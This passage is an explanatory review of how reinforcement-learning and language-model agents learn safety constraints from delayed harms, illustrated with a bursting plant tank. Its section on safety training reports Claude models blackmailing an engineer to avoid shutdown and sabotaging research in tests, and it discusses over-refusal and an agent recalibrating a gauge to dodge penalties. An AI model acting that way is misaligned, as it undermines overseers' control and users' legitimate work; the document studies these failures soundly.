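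The penalty might make an agent too cautious. Lipton and colleagues prove that it lowers the agent's average reward by at most λε if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fear model is accurate, and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in dangerous states. In the Atari games λ was 0.5, so if ε were 1%, the loss would be at most 0.005. In the hill game λ was 40, so the same ε would allow a loss of up to 0.4, a much weaker guarantee.

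The results depend on the fear radius. When agents had to balance a pole on a moving cart, some of those with a short radius survived for millions of steps while others kept failing. In the bad runs, the fear model's warnings came only in the last five moves, too late to save the pole. The fear radius therefore has to reach back to before failure becomes unavoidable, and Lipton and colleagues increased it to 20.

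A radius of 20 would be too small for a delayed harm. Suppose a run of the plant lasts 100 steps, A raises the pressure limit at step 70, and the tank bursts at step 100. The algorithm marks the 20 states from step 80 to step 99 as dangerous, although nobody did anything wrong in them. It also puts step 70 on the safe list, so the fear model learns from the responsible decision as an example of safety. A radius of 30 would include step 70, along with 29 steps in which nobody did anything wrong, but nobody knows the right radius before the first burst.

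How much harm this does depends on what the state records. If it contains only ordinary readings of temperature and flow, the fear model learns to rate ordinary readings as dangerous. If it also contains the pressure limit, the raised limit appears in all 20 dangerous states but in only 9 of the 79 safe ones. A fear model that used only the limit would then put the danger at about 90% whenever the limit was raised. Raising the limit leads immediately to such a state, so A's action would be penalized after all. A short window can therefore reveal an old cause if that cause left a lasting mark on the recorded state.

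### Copying a label to every step

A person watching a run can often say roughly where it became unsafe. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) presents RLSF, a method that uses this information. The program divides a run into segments, and an evaluator labels a segment unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe step. RLSF then has to work out which steps were unsafe.

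In principle, the probability that a segment is safe is the product of the probabilities that its steps are. But this product collapses in long segments. If each of 1,000 steps is 99% likely to be safe, the product is about 0.00004, and training on such tiny numbers is unstable. RLSF instead copies each segment's label to every step in it, then estimates

probability that a step is safe = G / (G + U)

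where G is how often that combination of state and action appears in safe segments and U is how often it appears in unsafe ones. If the result is below 1/2, RLSF treats the step as unsafe.

If the labels are correct, an unsafe step never appears in a safe segment, so RLSF classifies every unsafe step in its training data as unsafe. Its only mistakes are to classify harmless steps as unsafe when they appear more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. If a policy's estimated cost is within the limit, its true cost is therefore within the limit too, but the policy may be needlessly cautious. Only single-step segments are guaranteed to prevent these mistakes.

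When the evaluator labels whole runs, RLSF can count an action as unsafe even if it played no part in the harm. In the plant, a fourth agent switches on the ventilation fan whenever a production order arrives. Suppose the tank bursts in 60% of the runs with a production order and in no others. The fan then gets a 40% probability of being safe, and RLSF counts ventilation as unsafe. If the tank burst in only 40% of those runs, RLSF would allow the fan, although the fan doesn't affect the tank in either case.

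When harm is delayed, an evaluator may mark only the segment in which the tank bursts as unsafe, and label the earlier segment containing A's change as safe. RLSF can't correct this, because it assumes that the evaluator recognises an unsafe step when it happens. It divides blame within a segment, but the evaluator still has to find the earlier segment that contains the cause.

Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on 11 simulated robot tasks, using a program with access to the true costs as the evaluator. On seven of them, RLSF came within about 80% of the performance of an algorithm that was given the costs. A walking robot exceeded its speed limit in only 0.05% of steps, although the evaluator gave just one label per run. But on the four tasks with small obstacles, which the robot touched only briefly, the evaluator had to label every step. It also labeled every step in a set of driving tasks,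 where an untrained driver was so unsafe that every long segment would have counted as unsafe.

The costs RLSF learned also worked for a robot with a different body, without new labels. This suggests that they reflect something about the hazards, not just one robot's behavior.

### One factor per step

RLSF needs to know how much cost a run may accumulate before it becomes unacceptable. Low, Gong and Kumar (2026), in *TraCeS*, do without this threshold and learn only from labels that accept or reject a run up to some point. They train a neural network to estimate, after each step, the probability that the run has not yet broken the constraint. The estimate for a run of T steps is a product with one factor per step:

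P(no violation by step T) = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_T

where f₁ is the estimate after the first step and every later factor is

f_t = P(no violation by step t) / P(no violation by step t − 1)

A factor near 1 means that the step added little evidence of a violation, while a much smaller factor marks a sharp drop. TraCeS turns each factor into a cost by taking its negative logarithm. For example:

| Step | P(no violation yet) | Factor | Cost |
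|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| 4 | 0.171 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The costs add up to 1.77, which is −ln(0.171), and step 3 receives about 91% of the total. Because the costs are additive, a standard algorithm for learning under constraints can use them. To make at least 90% of runs acceptable, the developers cap the average cost per run at −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. This cap is stricter than the 90% target, so a policy that meets it also meets the target if the network's estimates are accurate.

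TraCeS assumes that violations are irreversible, so the estimated probability can never rise during a run. The assumption holds for a burst tank, but not for a rule that the plant must end each day with its usual pressure limit, because an agent that changes the limit can restore it before the day ends. Since no factor can be greater than 1, a step that prevents a disaster also gets no more credit than a step that does nothing.

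The factors also measure whether a violation has *already* happened, not whether one is coming. After A raises the limit on day 1, the tank stays intact for 29 days, so an accurate network would give A's change a factor of 1 and put the whole drop at the burst. RUDDER would behave differently because it predicts how a run will end. In tests by Low and colleagues, the costs peaked near the moment when the run crossed the true safety threshold, which fits this analysis. TraCeS is good at finding when a constraint was broken, but the algorithm that trains the policy still has to propagate the cost back to the action that caused it, with the usual problems of credit assignment.

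If the only label comes at the end of a run, the network never learns that the tank was still whole on day 1. It might place the drop on A's change if raised limits are common in rejected runs and rare in accepted ones. It might equally place the drop on the fan. Low and colleagues explain that credit goes to steps that are "diagnostic of violation", meaning disproportionately common in rejected runs, so it reflects correlation. They don't claim to recover the true cost of each step.

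Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 simulated tasks in which a run was acceptable if its total cost was at most 25. Its average cost was below 25 on all 12, ranging from 11.3 to 24.7. A simpler method given equally little information averaged below 25 on only five. RLSF, which was given the threshold, stayed below it on seven of the eight tasks where they tried it, often by a wide margin. Even a standard algorithm that was given the true costs exceeded 25 on five of the 12.

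These are good results for a method given so little information, but with an average of 24.7, many individual runs can still exceed 25, which matters if each of them is a catastrophe. In these experiments, TraCeS had labels for every fifth or twentieth step. With only one label at the end of each run, its average cost was below 25 on two of four tasks.

Low and colleagues also tried human labels, asking a person to judge whether a simulated robot fell over within 150 steps. With 100 labelled runs per agent, the robot stayed up in 67% of test runs under TraCeS and 50% under RLSF. Each method had only 30 test runs, so this is weak evidence that TraCeS is better.

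A safety monitor that halts a run provides a similar label. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) points out that the halt doesn't directly show which earlier action led to the violation. Its method spreads the label over the steps of recorded runs and then trains a policy on the resulting costs. A system that learns only from recordings can't try a different action to check whether the costs were assigned to the right steps.

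### Penalising an agent only for what it caused

*Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation* (Herlau, 2022) builds a definition of actual cause into the penalty. In its example, Albert wants to camp in a dry forest. A safe campsite is worth 10 points. An unsafe one is easier to reach and worth 20, but a campfire there will burn down the forest, which carries a penalty of 100. A pyromaniac will burn the forest down anyway. If the penalty applies whoever starts the fire, Albert's total is −90 at the safe site and −80 at the unsafe one, so an agent that maximises its reward learns to start the fire.

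Herlau's method starts with a causal model, in which the forest burns if Albert camps unsafely or the pyromaniac acts, much like the two valves on the tank. After a fire, it lists the actual causes according to Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition. Unsafe camping is on the list even though the forest would have burned without it. For each cause, the method then asks how much sooner the agent made it happen:

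blame = 1 − (expected time until the event, given the action) / (longest time the agent could have expected)

The method sets the penalty to the highest blame multiplied by the cost of the fire. In the experiment, the agent's blame was 0.989 for the unsafe campfire and 0.002 for the pyromaniac's fire. Unsafe camping was then worth 20 − 98.9 = −78.9 points to the agent, and safe camping was worth 10 − 0.2 = 9.8. The trained agents camped safely and scored about −90 on the original scale, while ordinary agents burned down the forest and scored −80.

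Herlau measures time because frequencies would be misleading here. If the agent burns the forest first, the run ends before the pyromaniac can act. If Herlau counted how often the pyromaniac acted, the agent would seem able to control him by starting a fire. The method also handles delay, since a dangerous action continues to receive blame while later actions are harmless. The blame disappears only if the agent returns to a state in which the harm is far off.

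In the tank case, this approach could penalise both B and C, which changing one action at a time can't do. The result depends on the 2005 definition. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, B and C are only parts of a joint cause, so the method would also have to penalise parts of causes.

This method requires someone to supply the causal model and specify how the system's states determine the model's variables. Herlau tested it on one toy problem with a correct model, so the test doesn't show how well it works with a wrong one. An agent that only avoids causing fires also has little reason to report the pyromaniac, unless the model includes the agent's silence as a cause.

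When several agents contribute to a harm, a learning method can correct each by a different amount. *CARGO* (2026), which trains vehicles to drive cooperatively, requires agents with more causal responsibility to reduce their risk by more, while keeping their new policies close to the old ones. In the tank example, if CARGO used degrees of responsibility, it would make a large correction to A and smaller ones to B and C.

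### Cause or correlation?

The methods differ mainly in how much of the attribution somebody has to do for them:

| Method | What it needs | Where the blame goes | What the blame tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's model | An oracle that can judge any transcript | The whole run | The oracle's judgment |
| Intrinsic fear | A way to recognise catastrophes, and a fear radius | The last steps before the catastrophe | Closeness in time |
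| RLSF | Labels on segments, and a cost threshold | Steps seen more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones | Correlation |
| TraCeS | Labels that accept or reject runs so far, and a target rate | Steps at which the estimated chance of no violation drops | Correlation, usually near the violation |
| Herlau's method | A causal model, and a link from states to its variables | Actual causes that the agent brought about sooner | Causation, if the model is right |

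An agent that tries different actions can correct some false correlations. Suppose the recorded state includes production orders, and the fourth agent sometimes leaves the fan off during one. If the tank bursts just as often with the fan off, RLSF will assign the same cost to both choices, and the agent will have no reason to avoid the fan. If the state leaves out the orders, the fan will still look dangerous, as it does in hindsight credit assignment.

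Correlation is sometimes enough to prevent a catastrophe. A monitor can stop the plant when it detects a dangerous pattern, even if the cause is unknown. But a constraint on actions has to target the cause, since forbidding use of the fan would leave the tank just as likely to burst.

### Written rules for language-model agents

Agents built on language models can also follow constraints written as explicit rules. If a rule names the forbidden action, a program can attribute each violation immediately. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) trains agents with a program that checks every action against such rules, for example a ban on destructive commands. The penalty for a violation applies to the text of the offending action, while the reward for completing the task applies to the whole run. On a set of command-line tasks, these agents committed 0.66 violations per run, compared with 3.71 for agents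 trained on outcomes alone. Both groups completed only about a tenth of the tasks.

When Li and Shi penalised agents without rewarding them for the task, the agents learned to do nothing. They therefore recommend penalising harmful actions but never omissions. That is sensible for an agent that might become passive, but it would leave the supervisor's failure on day 29 unpenalised. Their method also allows a small reward for meeting an obligation, so a plant could reward an automated supervisor for halting when an alarm sounds.

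Nobody can write every rule in advance, so Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Organizational Control Layer*, have a program propose a new rule after an agent breaks a policy. The program does not identify which component was the root cause. The researchers then run the same test negotiations with and without the rule, and keep it only if it stops violations without increasing the number of harmless actions blocked. Three of the 26 families of candidate rules passed.

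In later negotiations with hostile buyers, those three rules cut the share with a violation from 57.0% to 31.1%. Using one rule from each of the 26 families cut it to 28.9%, but wrongly blocked something in 13.3% of the negotiations with honest buyers, where the three tested rules blocked nothing. Testing a rule can evidently make up for a rough attribution when the failure is easy to re-enact. A plant would need a good simulation to test its rules in the same way.

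A failure can also reveal a gap in the safeguards around an agent. In *SHE*, Qu, Mao and colleagues (2026) use a language model to diagnose failed runs and choose which safeguard to edit: the agent's standing instructions, its list of safety rules, its memory of past failures or its permissions to use tools. They keep an edit only if it passes a check on both safety and usefulness. On one benchmark, this reduced the share of successful attacks from 8.6% to 5.5%. Most of the protection came from the initial safeguards, since 34.6% of attacks succeeded with no defence. For the tank, such a diagnosis might lead the plant to require approval for changes to the pressure limit, a rule that would also cover agents other than A.

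### Asking for help before the first catastrophe

An agent trained with intrinsic fear can't start learning what to fear until a catastrophe has happened, and RLSF and TraCeS need examples of unsafe runs. That is acceptable in a simulator but not in a chemical plant. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies agents that can ask a mentor what to do. It treats the reward in each round as the chance of avoiding a catastrophe in that round, so the agent's overall chance of avoiding one is the product of the rewards.

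Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent must either ask the mentor constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough that standard methods could learn it if mistakes were recoverable, the agent can ask less and less often and still end up performing almost as well as the mentor. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) proposes that agents ask whenever a situation is unlike anything they have experienced, so that they never have to try the dangerous action themselves. This relies on lessons from one situation carrying over to similar ones.

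When a harm is delayed, the mentor has to recognise the danger long before any sign of it appears. If A had asked on day 1 whether to raise the limit, the supervisor might have seen no reason to object. After this burst, a mentor at another plant could give a better answer if the investigators had attributed it to the pressure limit and not to the fan.

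## What wrong attributions do to learned constraints, and how to correct them

If investigators blamed the fan for the burst, the plant would stop ventilating the building for no reason, and A could go on raising the pressure limit. A constraint can also be wrong when the investigators are nearly right. It may cover too much or too little, or it may penalize a visible sign of the danger instead of its cause.

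| Error | Example at the plant | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The system forbids a harmless action | No agent may run the fan | Running the fan in a test doesn't raise the risk, or the tank bursts with the fan off |
| The harmful action stays allowed | A may still raise the limit | Bursts and near misses are more common when the limit is raised |
| The constraint is too broad | No agent may change the limit, even to lower it | Overseers keep granting exceptions, and the exceptions do no harm |
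| The constraint is too narrow | A may not raise the limit, but other agents may | Harm or near misses occur just outside the rule |
| The penalty falls on a sign of the harm | Agents lose reward whenever the pressure gauge reads high | The gauge disagrees with an independent measurement |

If an agent loses reward for every high reading on a tank's pressure gauge, it can avoid the penalty by recalibrating the gauge, which leaves the tank just as likely to burst. The gauge is still useful for an alarm, because high pressure does come before a burst.

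### Why a false ban lasts

A system can represent its belief about an action's risk as a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose average is a/(a + b). It adds 1 to a after each catastrophe it attributes to the action, and 1 to b after each safe use. Suppose it starts with Beta(1, 99), an average of 1%, for the risk that running the fan will burst the tank. It forbids any action with an estimated risk above 1.5%.

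Now the tank bursts and the system wrongly charges the fan. Its belief becomes Beta(2, 99), and the estimate rises to

2/101 ≈ 1.98%

so it forbids the fan. After n more safe uses the estimate would be 2/(101 + n), which first falls below 1.5% when n is 33. Thirty-three safe uses would therefore lift the ban, but the ban prevents them, and the estimate stays at 1.98% indefinitely.

Given that estimate, it would look reckless to run the fan 33 times just to find out. The probability of at least one more burst, according to the system's own beliefs, is

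1 − (99/101 × 100/102 × … × 131/133) ≈ 44%

The true probability that the fan would burst the tank is zero, but nothing in the system's records shows this.

Meanwhile the ban will probably seem to work. If the tank bursts about once in 1,000 days regardless of the fan, the first year after the ban has a 69% chance of passing without a burst. Anyone who compares that year with the day of the accident may conclude that the ban protected the tank.

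Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this pattern the hot stove effect. The name refers to Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and afterwards would not sit on a cold one either. Learners repeat what has worked and drop what has not, so they rarely find out when a dropped option was better than it first appeared. Denrell and March conclude that this biases learning against risky and unfamiliar options, even if the learner does not dislike risk.

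The bias remains even if the learner tries an option less often instead of giving it up. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which an option pays 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries it twice, then tries it ten more times if the average so far is above 0, but only once more if it is below. The learner's final estimate averages −0.141 and is below 0 in about 59% of cases. A bad start affects the estimate more because fewer new results follow it. If the first two results average −1, they make up two of the three results and the expected final estimate is −2/3, whereas if they average +1, they make up two of twelve and the expected final estimate is 1/6.

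Correct statistical reasoning doesn't entirely remove the problem. Denrell proves that learners who use Bayes' rule have the right beliefs on average, however they decide when to collect more evidence. But if they collect more evidence about options that look good, and both the payoffs and their prior beliefs follow normal distributions, most of them end up with an estimate that is too low. The average stays correct because a minority overestimate by a larger amount. An operator with many plants should therefore expect most of them to undervalue some useful actions, even if none makes a calculation error.

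Having many plants can also help. If 100 plants each run the fan once a day and only the one with the burst tank stops, the other 99 will record 33 safe uses within a day. But if one shared model controls all 100 plants and learns the ban from a single burst, every fan stops at once and no plant records any more safe uses.

### How the real cause gains a record of safety

When the system attributes the catastrophe to the fan, it also lowers its estimate of the real cause's risk, because it records A's change as one more safe use of a raised limit. If its prior for raising the limit was also Beta(1, 99), the estimate falls to 1/101, or 0.99%, when it should have risen to 1.98%. The same error occurs in the intrinsic fear method of Lipton and colleagues when the cause lies outside the method's fear radius.

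Evidence against this error eventually appears, because A can raise the limit again. If raising the limit bursts the tank one time in 20, the next burst will come after A has raised it about 20 more times, on average. The error is therefore corrected only after another tank bursts, perhaps killing people.

Even a second burst may not be enough to make the system forbid raising the limit. Suppose A raises the limit 32 more times without a burst, then once more with one, and the system attributes that burst correctly. Its estimate for raising the limit is now 2/134, or 1.49%, so it still allows the action. If it had also attributed the earlier burst to the raised limit, the estimate would be 3/134, or 2.24%, and it would forbid the action. Correcting the old record is therefore as important as getting the new attribution right.

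A second burst is also evidence about the fan. If the fan was off at the time, the tank can burst without it. The fan and the raised limit could still be two separate causes of bursts, but the only reason to suspect the fan was that it was running during the first one.

After a catastrophe, wrongly banning an action usually does less harm than missing the real cause, because the ban rules out only one action, while a missed cause can destroy a plant. But a false ban can also be catastrophic if the banned action was a safeguard. If the fan clears flammable vapour from the building, banning its use after one disaster could cause another by letting the vapour build up and explode.

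### Superstition in pigeons

The classic experiment on false attribution, reported in B. F. Skinner's *'Superstition' in the Pigeon*, used rewards. A clock gave hungry pigeons food at regular intervals, whatever they were doing. Six of the eight birds developed a clear ritual. One turned anticlockwise about the cage between meals, and another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner. Skinner proposed that each bird repeated whatever it happened to be doing when the food came, and was often doing it again when the next food came.

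The rituals could be very persistent. One bird learned to hop from side to side, and after Skinner stopped the food, it hopped more than 10,000 times before it nearly stopped. When he restarted the food, the hopping returned. After it died out again and he restarted the food once more, the bird began walking about the cage instead. The change suggests that hopping had no special connection with food.

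A learner that never runs the plant's fan is in a similar position to the hopping bird. The tank stays intact each day the fan is off, just as food followed the hopping. To discover that these habits do nothing, the learner would have to run the fan and the bird would have to stop hopping.

Skinner's account also resembles the learning methods that give most credit to whatever happened last. But Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the experiment while recording each bird's behaviour second by second, and found that timing alone did not predict what the birds would do. Early in training, three of the four birds fed regardless of their behaviour spent most of their time with their heads in the food opening. This was also what they were most often doing when food arrived, so on Skinner's account it should have become their ritual. Instead, the birds abruptly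 stopped and began pecking the wall near the opening. One bird that had not pecked in any of its first seven sessions switched to pecking in its eighth.

Pigeons eat by pecking, so Staddon and Simmelhag argue that expecting food brings out food-related behaviour, from which reward then selects. They also found that just after a meal, when more food was unlikely, the birds did other things, such as turning in circles or flapping. Some of Skinner's rituals may have been of this kind, but this is hard to check. As Steele (2019) points out in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, Skinner's report left out many details, including the number of sessions and how close each behaviour was to the food.

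The reinterpretation seems better supported, although pecking did not explain every case. One bird kept its head in the food opening until the schedule changed. The reinterpretation matters for AI because a learner's errors may depend on what it was already disposed to do as well as on coincidences in the data, so two systems with identical records of the burst could attribute it to different causes.

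### Taste aversion and built-in suspicion

Rats have a disposition that helps them attribute harms to the right causes. In a 1966 experiment, John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats sweetened water from a spout that set off a light and a noise when they licked it. As Garcia (1981) recounts, rats that received electric shocks later avoided water that came with the light and noise but not sweet water, while rats that became ill did the opposite. Garcia's group then repeated the experiment with food pellets that differed in size or taste. Shocked rats learned to avoid pellets by their size, and ill rats learned to avoid them by their taste.

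*The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, a later review, notes that the original experiment lacked important controls, which subsequent research supplied. The finding is still the standard example of animal learning that favours some causes over others.

This bias is especially useful when harm is delayed. Rats can learn to avoid a taste even if they fall ill an hour or more after drinking. By then a rat has done many other things, and blaming the most recent one would usually be wrong. Ignoring everything except food and drink removes most of the false candidates.

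Engineers can give a learning system a similar bias in the form of prior odds. Suppose they think that a change to a pressure setting is 20 times as likely to burst a tank as a change to the ventilation. The timing of the burst favours the fan by 4 to 1, because the fan was running that morning and A had acted 29 days earlier. Multiplying the two gives odds of

20 × 1/4 = 5 to 1

in favour of the pressure setting, or a probability of 83%. A system with no prior preference would have given the fan 80%.

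The same bias misleads when the harm has an unusual cause. *Development of food aversions during illness* (Bernstein, 1994) describes an experiment in which children ate an unfamiliar ice cream before chemotherapy that causes nausea. Some weeks later, they were much less willing to eat that ice cream than comparison patients. They had acquired an aversion to the food even though the drugs had made them ill. Similarly, a system that always treats pressure settings as the likely cause of harm would be slow to detect that vibration from the fan had cracked a pipe.

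Doctors have used the bias to protect patients. Mattes (1994), in *Prevention of food aversions in cancer patients during treatment*, studied 209 patients, some of whom received a "scapegoat", such as a fruit drink, before their first treatments. Those who developed an aversion to the scapegoat formed 30% fewer aversions to their ordinary food. Nobody could choose which patients would develop the scapegoat aversion, and those who did may have differed in other ways, so the result is not conclusive.

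Engineers could test a learning method for wrong attributions by adding a variable to the plant's log that cannot affect the tank, such as a random number drawn each hour, and checking whether the method attributes any of the harm to it. If it does, the method would probably also penalise actions that did not cause the harm.

### What noisy labels do

The clearest measurements of wrong labels in constraint learning come from Low and colleagues, who deliberately flipped some of the labels that TraCeS learned from. A safe part of a run might therefore carry the label "violated", and the reverse. They gave the method 1,000 labelled runs for each trained agent and set the cost limit at 25. These are the results for three of the four simulated robots:

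| | No wrong labels | 5% wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, average cost | 18.0 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 49.0 |
| Ant, average cost | 16.3 | 15.9 | 24.4 | 17.2 |
| AntRun, average cost | 23.0 | 21.0 | 18.8 | 25.8 |
| AntRun, average reward | 494 | 469 | 364 | 310 |

In Hopper, costs exceeded the limit by more than a third when only 5% of the labels were wrong, although Low and colleagues describe costs as near or below the limit with up to 10% wrong. Hopper's results varied so much between training runs that the exact figures mean little. In AntRun, the agent was safer than before at 10% noise but had lost about a quarter of its reward, which suggests that it was avoiding harmless behaviour. Wrong labels can therefore make a learned constraint too weak or too strict, and it may be hard to predict which.

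Sparse labels had a similar effect on some tasks. When the method received a label every 100 steps instead of every 20, the cost for Walker2d, a two-legged robot, rose from 22.6 to 28.0, and its reward fell by about a sixth. Low and colleagues suggest that having fewer labels makes it harder to separate behaviour that merely accompanies violations from behaviour that indicates them. On Ant, however, the method did slightly better with fewer labels.

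These experiments probably understate the danger of misattribution, because the errors were random. If a fraction e of labels is flipped at random, an action whose runs are truly unsafe with probability p appears unsafe with probability

e + p(1 − 2e)

If 20% of labels are flipped at random, a true risk of 60% looks like 56%, and a true risk of 0% looks like 20%. The dangerous action still looks worse, so the system will eventually identify it with enough data. But if the labeller blames the fan every time the tank bursts, more data makes the system more confident that the fan is dangerous.

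Random errors are also worse when harm is rare. With the same 20% noise, a true risk of 1% looks like 20.6%, and it takes an enormous number of runs to distinguish that from the 20% of a harmless action. Overseers therefore need much more accurate labels for rare catastrophes than for everyday mistakes.

### Safety training that is too narrow or too broad

In tests in 2025, some of Anthropic's Claude models blackmailed an engineer in fictional dilemmas to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether the company's safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, other training had produced it as a side effect, or the safety training had left a gap. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Almost all of the safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations, whereas the tests let the models use tools.

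To correct the behaviour, researchers generated about 10,000 training examples, similar to the tests, in which an assistant could have done something unethical to further its goal but did not. Training on these reduced the rate of bad behaviour on three such tests only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also explained the assistant's ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of them to about 1%.

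However, training close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. The equivalent in the tank case would be penalising high gauge readings until no gauge reads high. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, had some training close to the test and almost never blackmailed anyone in that test, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have this training.

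A different set of examples, in which a person faced the ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice, did better than the original set with about a tenth as much data. Training on it lowered the test score as much as the large set of test-like cases had, and gave the best overall result in an older version of the company's audit. The quality of the explanations also mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped the step that rewrote the answers to fit Anthropic's principles, the failure rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

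A learned constraint can attach to an irrelevant detail, such as a name. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The model had apparently learned partly how *Claude* should behave, not only how an AI should. At the plant, a rule that binds A but not an identical agent with another name would fail in the same way.

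This is good evidence that narrow training can hide a problem, and reasonable evidence that teaching reasons helps. It comes from one company's tests, mostly on two older models. The researchers say they don't fully understand why some of their methods succeed, so the explanations may have worked partly because they were better written.

Safety training can also be too broad. A model that has learned to refuse requests for help with violence may refuse to explain how to kill a process on a computer. Like the ban on the fan, this over-refusal persists because a refusal produces no evidence about what would have happened if the model had answered. To detect it, developers have to test the model on harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a test set of only dangerous requests.

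### Collecting evidence without another catastrophe

The safest way to correct a constraint is to learn from events less serious than the catastrophe. Suppose the pressure exceeds the tank's old limit on 10% of days when an agent has raised the limit, and on 1% of other days. An investigator would see about three of these near misses a month with the raised limit, but only about one every three months without it. She could discover the danger long before a second tank burst.

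Near misses are less useful for showing that the fan was wrongly blamed, because a forbidden action produces no near misses either. They may also have different causes from the catastrophe. For example, counting pressure spikes would not detect a tank that is rusting through. Penalising agents for each near miss they report also gives them a reason to report fewer.

The system can use simulated trials to lift a ban on an action. It could count each simulated use as a tenth of a real one to allow for flaws in the simulation, so 330 safe runs would lift the ban on the fan. That discount protects against small inaccuracies but not against a missing mechanism. If the fan can crack a pipe by vibration and the simulation leaves out vibration, every run will be safe, and adding more runs won't reveal the danger. As with any replay, the simulation should first reproduce the original accident.

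### Spreading the blame

An investigator who is unsure of the cause could divide the charge. Suppose she thinks there is a 70% chance that the raised limit burst the tank and a 30% chance that the fan did. She can add 0.7 of a catastrophe to one record and 0.3 to the other, with the remainder counting as safe use:

| | Chance that it was the cause | New estimate of its risk | Forbidden? |
|---|---|---|---|
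| Raised limit | 70% | 1.7/101 ≈ 1.68% | Yes |
| Fan | 30% | 1.3/101 ≈ 1.29% | No |

This avoids the false ban. But if the two explanations are equally likely, each estimate is 1.5/101, or 1.49%, and the system forbids neither action. Spreading blame over more candidates makes each even less likely to cross the threshold. The plant would then operate as before, even after a catastrophe, because nobody was sure what to change.

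It is safer to restrict all the seriously suspected actions for a short time while someone tests them. The system should also store the competing explanations as well as the averages. If a simulation later rules out the fan, the investigator can transfer its 0.3 to the raised limit, whose estimate becomes 1.98%. She should reserve some probability for a cause that nobody has listed. Otherwise, if the real cause is missing from the list, the listed actions will get all the blame for harm they didn't cause.

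### Asking before trying again

The plant could require an agent to ask an overseer before using the fan, instead of forbidding its use. The agent could then complete its 33 safe uses under supervision. This would take a few days if agents need the fan ten times a day, but nearly three years if they need it once a month. The overseer would also need a better reason to approve the request than the system had to refuse it, and someone who has read only the report blaming the fan will probably say no.

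In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut acknowledges that human help may be slow and that one supervisor can handle only a limited number of agents. He argues that agents should act cautiously until help arrives, and that people should not deploy them in high-stakes work if they cannot at least partly supervise them.

A harder problem is that a system may not be uncertain about a wrong attribution. In an example Plaut discusses, researchers trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent collected it about 95% of the time. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. Until then, everything the agent had seen fitted both explanations of its success, reaching the coin and reaching the wall.

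In experiments on when such an agent should ask for help, elaborate methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than asking at random. Two simple methods did better. One asked when no action seemed clearly best to the agent, and the other asked with a fixed probability at every step, so an agent that took a long time was likely to ask eventually. Plaut says all the methods had moderate success at best, and that asking after a delay worked only because running to the wall does no harm in this game. An agent that is wrongly confident about raising a pressure limit might burst the tank before it asks. For actions that could cause a catastrophe, people should therefore decide in advance when an agent must ask, rather than rely on the agent's own uncertainty.

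### Recording reasons and reviewing old rules

If the plant records only the rule "do not run the fan", a later reviewer can't check whether the rule is justified. The plant should also record which harm led to the rule, what evidence linked the fan to that harm, which other explanations the investigators considered and what finding would change their minds. The entry might read: "The fan was running when the tank burst. We have not tested whether production orders explain this. We will withdraw the rule if, during orders, the tank bursts as often with the fan off as with it on."

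Reasons also help people and agents apply a rule to new cases. If A was restricted because the steel can't withstand the higher pressure, the restriction covers other agents too and doesn't prevent anyone from lowering the limit. But a wrong reason can lead to errors in new cases. An agent that believes fans burst tanks may also switch off the extractor hoods. Investigators should therefore mark each reason as tested or untested, and agents should apply only the tested ones to new cases.

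Recording reasons takes much less time than reviewing them. A plant with hundreds of learned constraints can't retest them all, so it makes sense to start with those that are most burdensome and have the weakest evidence. The ban on ventilation would be among the first. Untested bans could also have an expiry date, which would require someone to decide whether to renew them.

Reviewers would expect years without a burst whether a rule is useless or works perfectly, so they have to be careful about counting those years as evidence. If they treat them as a reason to relax the rules, they will eventually remove the ones that were preventing disasters. Denrell and March identify the same trade-off in learning generally. Anything that protects a learner from rejecting good options too quickly, such as learning more slowly, also makes it more likely to persist with bad ones.

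When a review favours lifting a ban, the plant can limit the damage in case the reviewers are wrong. It could run the fan first in a simulation, then at one site while an overseer watches, with the pressure limit at its old value and nobody near the tank. The other plants would keep the ban until that site had recorded its 33 safe uses.
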